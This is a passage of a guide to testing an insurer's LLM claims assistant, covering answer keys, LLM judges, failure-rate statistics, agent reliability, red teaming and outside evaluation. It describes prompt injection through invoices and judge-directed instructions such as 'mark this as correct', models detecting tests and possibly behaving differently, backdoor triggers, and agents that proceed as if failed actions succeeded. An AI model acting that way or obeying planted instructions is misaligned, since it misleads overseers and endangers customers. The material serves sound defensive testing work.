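The insurer should require statements about cover, money and deadlines to be supported by the policy wording. It should exempt expressions of sympathy such as "I'm sorry to hear about your kitchen", which no policy wording supports. A fully supported answer can still be wrong if the search returned last year's policy, so the graders must compare the answer with the policy the customer holds.

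A score can also mislead if every fact counts equally. The Foundation gives the example of summarizing a report on a colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called polyps. A summary could include nearly everything and score highly, yet be useless because it omits the number of polyps. Similarly, an answer about a burst pipe might contain nine of the ten facts a policyholder needs but omit the 30-day limit for claiming. It would score 90%, yet the policyholder could lose the whole payment. For each question, the insurer should therefore mark the facts an answer must include to pass.

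### Building the test cases

Thirteen of the 17 pilot participants had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common problem. The testers drew on several sources, often for the same product. They simulated unusual situations for 10 products, used data specific to the product for nine, carried out red teaming on seven and ran standard benchmarks on five. All of these have a use for the insurer, but each has a weakness:

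| Source | Example from the pilot | The insurer's version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Softserve tested a medical summary tool at Changi General Hospital on old patient records | Questions from call-centre recordings, with names removed | People may ask things differently in a chat window |
| Questions written from documents | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind an insurer's road safety chatbot | Questions from each section of the policy wordings | They tend to borrow the document's vocabulary, and the document usually contains the answer |
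| Simulated users | Guardrails AI drew up user profiles with input from Changi Airport, then generated large numbers of prompts | A tenant in distress, a landlord with three policies, a customer who writes in Hungarian | Simulated customers may be more patient and articulate than real ones |
| Altered questions | Resaro introduced numerical and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant | Misspellings, wrong claim numbers, a policy that lapsed last month | The test covers only the alterations that someone thought of |
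| Attacks | PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to get harmful content from Changi Airport's chatbot | Invoices with hidden instructions, requests for a neighbour's claim | The result depends on the attacker's skill |
| Public benchmarks | AIDX ran general content-safety tests on a health chatbot | Tests for abusive or dangerous content | They contain nothing about the insurer's policies |

Call-centre recordings are the best starting point because real policyholders chose the questions. The insurer's claims handlers would still have to write an answer key for each question. Similarly, Changi General Hospital had historical records for individual patients, but people had to annotate them again before the tester could use them in automated tests.

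One test case might start with the customer message "water everywhere, am I covered". The test record might specify that the customer's policy covers burst pipes but excludes gradual leaks, and that the pipe burst yesterday. The answer key would require the assistant to ask what caused the flooding, explain what the policy covers, and give the 30-day deadline, and would forbid it to promise payment. A simulated customer could be set up to reveal the cause only if asked. Ideally, two claims handlers would independently write keys for some of the same cases. If they disagree about whether the policy pays, the insurer has to settle the question before it can mark the assistant wrong.

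As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. If the insurer wrote 50 prompts for each of 12 narrow topics, it would have 600, about the size of a typical test in the pilot. Those 600 prompts would be enough to expose common faults in each topic, but far too few to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

The mix of questions also affects the overall score. The insurer may want plenty of flood questions because floods are expensive and the rules are complicated. Suppose flood questions make up 30% of the test but only 5% of real conversations, and the assistant fails 10% of flood questions and 1% of the others. The raw failure rate is 3.7%. Weighted to match real use, it is about 1.5%. The insurer should look at both the weighted rate and the rate for each topic, because good answers on other topics don't help a customer whose house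 has flooded.

The insurer should show the vendor a few sample cases so that both understand the criteria, and keep the rest private. It also needs a reserve of unused cases for retesting.

### Testing inside the application

A product can give the right answer even when an intermediate step has failed. IMDA gives the example of an assistant that retrieves irrelevant documents but still answers correctly. The answer may have come from the model's training or a good guess, and the same failure may produce a wrong answer to the next question. The insurer can catch such failures only if it checks some of the intermediate steps.

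Changi General Hospital's product reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up for the patient according to a standard guideline. The original plan was to compare only the final output with a medical expert's answer. Softserve, the tester, also compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's, and ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of rules, to see which recommendation they implied.

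Together these checks help locate a fault. If the extracted facts are wrong, the model has misread the report. If the facts are right but the product's recommendation differs from what the decision tree implies, the model has misapplied the guideline. Ordinary code could run both checks, so the tester depended less on an LLM judge. The AI Verify Foundation notes that such testing takes more effort, so it best suits products where mistakes are serious.

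For the claims assistant, the insurer could check, in order, whether the software identified the right customer, whether the search returned the policy wording that applied on the date of the damage, whether the lookup opened the right claim, and whether the final answer agreed with both the wording and the claim record. Suppose 30 of 600 answers are wrong, and in 24 of those the search returned an outdated wording. The vendor can probably correct most of the errors by removing old documents from the search, and replacing the model would achieve little.

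For this, the insurer needs a trace, which is a log of what each part of the application received and produced. Testers of four products in the pilot had trouble because they couldn't get detailed enough traces. The vendor can supply a trace because the searches and lookups run in its own software.

### Choosing how to grade

People, fixed rules and LLM judges can all grade answers. In the pilot, testers used human review and LLM judges most often, each on 13 or 14 of the 17 products, and used fixed rules on nine or ten. The Foundation's table reverses the counts its text gives for human review and LLM judges.

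Rules work well when the right answer has a fixed form. A short program can check whether an answer contains the correct claim number or says "30 days". But the check for "30 days" would wrongly fail an answer that said "a month from tomorrow" when that was the correct deadline, and wrongly pass one that said "the 30 days have already started, so you needn't worry". For most questions about cover, someone or something has to interpret the whole answer.

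A qualified claims handler can grade the transcripts, but at three minutes each, 600 take 30 hours and 5,000 take 250 hours. An LLM judge can grade thousands much faster. It receives the question, the assistant's answer, the answer key and a written criterion, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. The insurer will get more reliable verdicts from specific questions, such as "Does the answer give the claim deadline in the key?", than from a request to rate the answer out of ten.

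According to IMDA, LLM judges can favor longer answers, give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next, and align poorly with what the tester wanted to measure. A judge may also share the weaknesses of the product it is grading. If both models confuse storm and flood damage, the judge will mark the assistant's mistake as correct.

In a guest article in the pilot report, PwC's Leigh Bates warned that a judge might be biased if it used the same model as the product, or one from the same family, but said that PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. Hong later found, in November 2026, that models preferred their own output to better human work. The work in that study was research, so the effect may be larger or smaller for claims enquiries. The insurer can reduce the risk cheaply by using a judge from a different developer than the assistant's model.

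It can test the judge for other faults before relying on it:

- Submit the same 100 answers twice and count how many verdicts change.
- Add polite but irrelevant sentences to some wrong answers and see whether the judge starts to pass them.
- Include answers that contain instructions addressed to the judge, such as "mark this as correct".
- Ask claims handlers to grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two.

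The comparison with claims handlers is the most important because the insurer can use it to correct the judge's results.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can err by missing a bad answer or flagging a good one. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If the insurer knows both, it can estimate the true failure rate from the share of answers the judge flagged.

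Flagged answers are a mixture of failures the judge caught and good answers it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

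Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers for completeness and flags 80 of them, or 8%. The comparison with claims handlers has shown that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of incomplete answers is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, or 4%. This means 40 of the 1,000 answers were incomplete, and the judge flagged 32 of them along with 48 of the 960 complete answers. Three in five flags were false alarms, and an assistant that appeared to exceed the insurer's 5% limit may meet it.

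The insurer shouldn't accept the product on that figure alone, because a small error in the specificity greatly changes the corrected failure rate. If claims handlers checked 500 good answers and the judge passed 95% of them, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 93% to 97%. At 93% the corrected failure rate is 1.4%, and at 97% it is 6.5%. Checking 2,000 good answers would roughly halve the uncertainty in the specificity.

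Sensitivity is harder to measure because bad answers are rare. A random sample of 500 answers with a 4% failure rate contains about 20 bad ones. The insurer can add more by having claims handlers insert errors into good answers, for example by changing a deadline or deleting a required document. These planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. If so, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low. With a sensitivity of 0.60 instead of 0.80, the corrected rate in the example would be 5.5%.

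The correction also assumes that the judge performs as well in the test as it did in the comparison. The insurer must remeasure both figures if it changes the judge, the judge's instructions or the kind of question. It may also need to remeasure them when the vendor changes the assistant's model, since a new model may make subtler mistakes.

The correction is of little use for very rare failures. If the true rate of wrong information were 0.1%, a judge with 95% specificity would flag about 5.1% of answers. It would flag 5% if there were no failures, and no affordable test could reliably distinguish the two figures. The insurer should use the judge as a filter instead. In a test of 5,000 conversations with five real failures, the judge would flag about 254, including four of the five failures. A claims handler could read all 254 in about 13 hours and discard the false alarms. Dividing the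 four confirmed failures by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of five failures, or 0.1%. Handlers should also read some of the unflagged conversations, especially those about large claims.

### Running the test and deciding

Before the run, the vendor should freeze the test copy, and the insurer should record the model snapshot, the system prompt version, the document library and all other settings. The insurer should also check the test copy's capacity, since slow or restricted access caused problems for five products in the pilot.

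The assistant may answer the same question differently each time, a problem that arose with three of the pilot's products. IMDA therefore recommends repeating at least part of the test. If the assistant gives the right deadline in four runs out of five, the insurer should record a 20% failure rate for that question rather than a pass. Repetition shows how stable the answers are, but asking 100 questions five times covers fewer situations than asking 500 questions once.

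An insurer comparing two vendors should use the same cases, judge and graders for both. The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants in the pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Until such standards exist, if one vendor's tester reports a score of 96% and the other's reports 94%, the difference may come from the testers rather than the products.

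The insurer then applies each threshold separately, because averaging across criteria would let fast, complete answers compensate for a leaked medical report. After any failure on the unacceptable list, the insurer should hold the release until the vendor has found and fixed the cause. The vendor must then pass the whole test again, because a stricter filter that stops one leak may also block ordinary questions about injuries. The retest should include cases from the reserve. Otherwise the vendor might correct only the answers that failed and leave the underlying fault in place.

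Some results will be too close to a limit to show whether the product meets it. The 4% estimate for incomplete answers is below the 5% limit, but the real rate could be above it. The insurer could have claims handlers grade several hundred more answers, or it could accept a narrower product. For instance, if most of the incomplete answers concerned floods, the vendor could send every flood question to the call centre and the insurer could test the remaining topics against the same limits.

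The insurer should record the decision, the criteria, the transcripts, the judge's measured accuracy and any exceptions the insurer allowed. If a manager releases the assistant despite a failed criterion, the record should name the manager and give the reason. A regulator or tribunal may later ask for both.

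## What a passed test proves about failure rates and attacks

Even if the assistant answers every question in the insurer's acceptance test correctly, it could still fail in service, and the insurer needs to know how often. For ordinary questions from policyholders, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker chooses what to send and tries something else when an attempt fails.

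### How often a product with a perfect score can still fail

Let p be the share of real conversations in which the assistant gives wrong information. If the test cases are independent of one another and representative of those conversations, the assistant passes each case with probability 1 − p, and all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

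(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors have used this shortcut for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

With 300 cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 200,000 conversations a year, that perfect score is compatible with 2,000 failures a year.

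| Cases, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The insurer's limit for wrong information is 0.1%, so it would need about 3,000 test cases with no errors to support a claim that the error rate is within that limit. The 600 prompts it might write for 12 narrow topics would support only a limit of 0.5%, even with no errors.

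The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Five failures in 5,000 cases give an estimate of 0.1% but an upper limit of about 0.21%. The insurer should calculate these limits with an exact method, because the usual margin of error relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for rare events. For example, the usual formula gives a margin of zero after a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

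The actual failure rate could be far below the upper limit. An assistant that passes 300 cases might fail in 1% of conversations or in one in a million. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether further training had made failures rarer. They made the failure more common by altering the model's output probabilities, then worked back to the original rate. A buyer with black-box access to a hosted product can't normally do that.

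The 95% is also easy to misread as the chance that the failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that chance, the insurer has to say how likely it thought different failure rates were before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through an example in which 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public safety test, produce no failures. Suppose the insurer initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After the test, the chance that it is 1% drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance that it is the higher one drops only to 44%. A perfect score on a test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

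### Testing for very rare failures

If a failure occurs in 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gives a rule of thumb of about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, which is far too few. That many prompts would produce one such failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of such tests would find none. Even a 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts.

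Mohiuddin mainly argued that random testing is impractical for rare failures, and the corrected figures strengthen that argument. Kaur goes further and argues that, below a certain failure rate, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. For the insurer, that evidence may come from the design of the application layer. If ordinary software restricts the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's claims, the insurer can inspect and test that restriction directly, and it depends much less on the model never requesting the wrong file.

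### Accepting a product that makes some mistakes

Few products will pass every case, and the insurer doesn't need them to when the faults are less serious. It can set the number of cases and how many failures it will tolerate, then calculate how often products of different quality would pass.

Suppose the insurer grades 200 answers for completeness and accepts the assistant if at most four are incomplete. For any true failure rate, the chance of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four failures:

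| True rate of incomplete answers | Incomplete answers a year | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 95% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 63% |
| 3% | 6,000 | 28% |
| 4% | 8,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 3% |

This plan suits the insurer's 5% limit on incomplete answers. A product that fails exactly 5% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected. Between those rates, luck has a large effect on the result. A vendor that wants to be confident of passing must therefore build a product that fails well under 5% of the time.

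The plan would be useless for wrong information. An assistant that misstated cover in 1% of conversations, ten times the insurer's limit, would pass 95% of the time. Requiring 3,000 cases with no failures would fix this but be hard on the vendor, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. A test of 10,000 cases that allows up to four failures would be fairer. A product that fails 0.02% of the time would pass about 95% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would pass about 3% of the time. If the insurer decides that this test costs too much, it should say that its own test can't confirm the 0.1% limit.

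Repeated attempts also weaken a test plan. An assistant that gives incomplete answers 3% of the time has a 28% chance of passing a single attempt. If the vendor can submit the same product three times, with new cases each time, it has about a 63% chance of passing at least once. The insurer should therefore record every attempt and allow a new one only after the vendor has changed something that could plausibly fix the fault.

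### Similar cases count for less

The calculations so far assume that each case adds new information. Test writers often break that assumption by rewording each of a few scenarios many times. The assistant will probably pass or fail most versions of a gradual-leak question together, depending on whether it understands the rule on gradual leaks.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to language models. For groups of equal size it is approximately:

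design effect = 1 + correlation × (cases per group − 1)

The correlation is 0 if the wordings in a group pass or fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose the insurer writes 30 scenarios in 10 wordings each and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 300 cases count as about 55 independent cases. If all of them pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 5.5% instead of 1%, or up to about 11,000 failures a year.

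New scenarios are a much better use of the claims handlers' time than more wordings, which would barely help. With three wordings per scenario, the insurer would have 90 cases, worth 45 independent ones. The other seven wordings add the equivalent of only ten more. Even with unlimited rewording, the 30 scenarios would be worth at most 60 independent cases.

A perfect score gives no information about the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The insurer can estimate it from an earlier version that did fail or, more cautiously, count only the 30 scenarios. For tests with some failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how closely the results in each group agree. This method works poorly when there are few groups. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian method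 designed for grouped questions gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

### Repeated runs and agents that must succeed every time

Repeating a question shows how stable the answer is, but a few runs can easily miss a frequent fault. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each safety prompt three times on each model and found no failure in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. Yet three clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt, and five clean runs with up to 45%. (These figures use the exact formula because 3/n is inaccurate for so few runs.) *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the verdict from a single run differed from the majority verdict over 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts.

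Repeated testing matters most for AI agents, which change records as well as answer questions. Researchers often report the share of tasks an agent completes on every one of k attempts, a measure that comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of simulated customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts.

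Newer models are better but still uneven. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, including 100 in car insurance, and ran each one 20 times. A typical insurance task was to check a customer's policy, collect missing details about an accident and create or update a claim. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent changed the right records and no others.

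| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. It would have completed almost none of them that consistently if every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which a buyer could identify and give to staff. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a buyer who watched a single demonstration might believe it could handle most of them. Its failures were spread over many tasks, which makes them harder to work around.

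Car insurance was the hardest of the five fields, with an average success rate of 33% across 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of attempts in retail but only 8% in insurance, so an insurer may learn very little from a vendor's success with an online shop. These figures come from invented records and simulated customers, and a product tuned to the work might do considerably better. The insurer's assistant also has an easier job because it only looks up claims. But most failures occurred when an agent couldn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. The insurer can test for that by making some lookups fail on purpose.

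An agent may also handle one example of a task but not another. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 types of office task, each with ten variants that changed details such as the records and field values. The best agent in one comparison succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten variants of only 40.6% of the task types.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. A task scored 1 for consistency if the agent always passed or always failed it, and 0 if the agent passed it half the time. Consistency was low for every model, even with randomness set to zero on the models that allowed it. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much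 less than accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a product needs to be more reliable the more it acts alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful to a claims handler who checks its work, but a policyholder using it at home has nobody to catch its mistakes. At 550 conversations a day, an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate would complete about 58% of days without an error. With a 1% failure rate, it would have fewer than one error-free day in 200.

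The insurer could run every question once, then repeat the ones where a mistake would be expensive, such as those about deadlines. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also recommends reporting success, consistency, rule-breaking and recovery from errors separately, and setting a minimum standard for each before the runs begin.

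### When the test does not resemble real use

Adding more cases to a test can't make up for an important difference between the test and real use, such as a different mix of questions. An assistant that fails 10% of flood questions and 1% of all others has an overall failure rate of about 1.5% when floods make up 5% of conversations. In the week after a storm they might make up 60%, and the rate would rise to 6.4% without any change to the assistant. The insurer can prepare by calculating the rate for a bad week as well as an average one, and by sending flood questions to staff if the result is unacceptable.

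Use can also change more slowly, and a limit calculated from earlier questions doesn't cover new kinds of questions. Policyholders may begin with simple questions about receipts and, once they trust the assistant, ask whether they should accept a settlement. The insurer may introduce a new policy or open the assistant to business customers.

A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Gemma, another open-weight model, almost never did so, but failed to refuse when it should have in 14.1%. Which of them fails more often depends on which faults are counted. A vendor that reports a 0.1% failure rate should state exactly what it counted.

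The model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest model scored highest. The researchers had prompted the models to look for signs of a test, so these scores don't show how often a model notices a test unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently.

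The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found little effect. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Searching the written reasoning for such remarks can't settle whether a model recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models represented test prompts and real prompts differently internally, so a model may register the difference without mentioning it.

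Whether the model recognises a test probably makes little difference to how it answers a question about receipts. It is more likely to matter when the insurer tests for harmful requests and leaked data, where a model might be unusually careful, or unusually careless if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. The insurer can reduce this risk by making the test look like ordinary business, with invented customers in its test copy who have plausible names rather than "Test User 4", realistic claim histories and typing errors.

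A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it because they are unlikely to include that trigger.

### Why attacks have no natural failure rate

Policyholders asking about a burst pipe aren't trying to fool the assistant, and the insurer can test it on a sample of their questions. An attacker can send any input, watch the response, keep what works and share it with others. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to attacks because there is no fixed population of them to sample from. If an assistant resists 300 attempts, that puts no limit on the chance that the next one will succeed, since it may come from someone more skilled.

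Kaur makes a related point about attack success rates. Changing the attack method, the scoring rule or the assumed attacker changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Two competitions that invited the public to attack AI agents illustrate this. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted both, with support from leading model developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
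|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The figures in the last row aren't comparable, so they don't show that security hardly changed between the competitions. The later competition used other models and scenarios, covered only instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and in most scenarios required the attacker to keep the user from noticing. The rate for the earlier competition also depends on the measure, because the organisers divided successes by user sessions and got an average of 12.7%.

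The results for single models vary just as much. In the later competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the highest rate for any model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, its rate rose to 45%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The lower figures reflect the efforts of a mixed crowd and the higher ones a set of proven attacks, so neither gives a model's true failure rate.

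In the later competition, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a low rate of successful attacks per attempt, but participants eventually broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. In the earlier competition, participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. When the researchers replayed selected attacks, most agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably safer in either competition.

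Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates don't measure security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a fraudster who uploads an invoice to the insurer's website would have to guess. But each attack in the study had only one turn, while a real attacker could return every day for a month. The models are also about a year old, so newer ones may resist better.

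The insurer's 2% limit for hidden instructions therefore makes sense only for a fixed set of attacks that the report describes. It is useful for comparing two vendors on the same set, but can't predict how many frauds will succeed. If each invoice had an independent 2% chance of working, a fraudster would have about an even chance of at least one success after 35 invoices, and a real fraudster would also learn from failed attempts. The insurer should assume that some attack will eventually succeed and ask how much damage it could do. For example, hidden instructions in an invoice can't make the assistant redirect a payment if it has no ability to change payment details.

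### What Microsoft learned from attacking its own products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summarises more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. The paper recommends starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards. For the insurer, that means starting with stolen medical details or a diverted payment before choosing a method of attack.

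The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks usually combined several weaknesses across the product, so testing the model alone would have missed them. In one video-processing application, the weakness was an outdated software component unrelated to the model. A claims assistant also has components outside the model, such as the software that opens uploaded invoices.

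Software can run many attacks quickly, and repeated attempts help show how likely a particular failure is. But Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on people to decide which risks matter, judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, and recognise harm in other languages and cultures. They also test what happens to users who mean no harm. One exercise examined how a chatbot responded to people in distress, which is relevant to an insurer whose customers may have just lost their homes.

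The Microsoft team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares several models' scores on the same known questions, whereas a red team looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet. Red teaming is never finished, because products and attacks keep changing. The realistic aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. A fraudster is unlikely to spend three weeks on a single €300 claim, but might do so to find a method that works on every claim.

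### What a red-team report can state

Red-team reports are hard to compare because testers mean different things by the term. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature. They conclude that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a set of questions to guide future exercises. For the claims assistant, a useful report would cover at least the following:

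| Subject | What the report should state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The exact version and settings | The test copy of 12 January, with all filters on |
| Attackers | Their skills and experience | Two specialists in AI security and one former claims handler |
| Effort | Hours, attempts and use of automated tools | 120 hours and 4,000 attempts, most of them automated |
| Access | What the attackers could see and do | A customer login and the system prompt, but no source code |
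| Goals | The harms they tried to cause | Opening another customer's claim, obtaining a false promise of payment |
| Findings | Each weakness, its consequences and how often the attack worked | One way to open another customer's claim, successful in 6 of 10 attempts |

The insurer can conclude from such a report that people with these skills and this access found one serious weakness in 120 hours. It can't conclude that the assistant has only one, or that the assistant resists 99% of attacks. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but no number of failed attempts can rule one out.

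A report with no findings may still be evidence that a product is strong, depending on how good the attackers were. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break a weak product 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the product is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. If a campaign would break weak and strong products equally often, its failure is no evidence either way. The insurer can check the attackers' ability by asking them to also attack a deliberately weakened copy, such as one with its filters switched off. If they can't break that copy either, their failure against the real product is little evidence that it is strong.

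The attackers should also test the vendor's repairs more than once. A successful attack may fail the next time even if nobody has changed the product. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not work reliably when repeated on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single attempt after the repair has a 50% chance of failing even if the vendor has fixed nothing. Five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time. Even after five failures, the attackers should try variations, in case the vendor has blocked only one wording.

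## Independent evaluation of the finished product

An insurer that runs its own tests of the claims assistant is judging a product that some of its managers already want to buy. An outside evaluator has less to lose from a bad result and may have skills the insurer's staff lack, such as experience in attacking similar products. In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, accepts part of this argument, agreeing that outsiders can use different methods to check a developer's safety conclusions and can supply expertise the developer lacks.

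An independent evaluator rarely knows the insurer's policies as well as the claims handlers do, so independent evaluation shouldn't replace the acceptance test. It is most useful for security testing, where the result depends heavily on the tester's skill, and for checking the insurer's own work. For example, the evaluator could regrade 200 transcripts from the acceptance test without seeing the original verdicts. If it found 12 wrong answers that the insurer's graders had passed, the insurer would know it had underestimated the failure rate.

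### Commissioning an evaluation

The insurer should hire and pay the evaluator itself if it can, because a vendor that pays can choose a lenient firm, narrow the scope or keep a bad report to itself. If the vendor already has a favourable report, the insurer can ask for the terms of the work and any earlier reports the vendor withheld.

A contract with an evaluator should settle at least six matters:

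| Matter | What to agree | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claims to test and the exact product version | Answers about cover and deadlines, leaks of customer data and hidden instructions, in English and Hungarian |
| Access | What the evaluator can see and do | The test copy, a customer login, the system prompt, and traces from the document search and claims lookup |
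| Test design | Who writes the cases, who grades them and what counts as a failure | 600 cases the vendor has not seen, with answer keys from two claims handlers |
| Conflicts of interest | Ties to disclose, and ties that disqualify | Recent or promised jobs, shares, and other work for the vendor or the model developer |
| Right to report | Who receives the findings and who can change them | The insurer and the vendor get the full report on the same day |
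| Exclusions | What the evaluator did not test, and why | Voice calls, because the insurer did not ask for them |

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US digital-rights group, observes that testing a system against defined standards can lead directly to action, such as fixing a fault or keeping a product off the market. The insurer should therefore set the evaluator's criteria and pass marks. It should also set aside some hours for an open-ended search for other harms, because its criteria cover only those it has already thought of.

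The vendor should be able to correct factual errors before the report is final, such as an answer marked wrong because the test copy held an outdated policy. But the vendor shouldn't be able to rewrite a conclusion or delay the report until after the insurer has signed. If the vendor disputes a finding, the evaluator can print the vendor's reply beside it.

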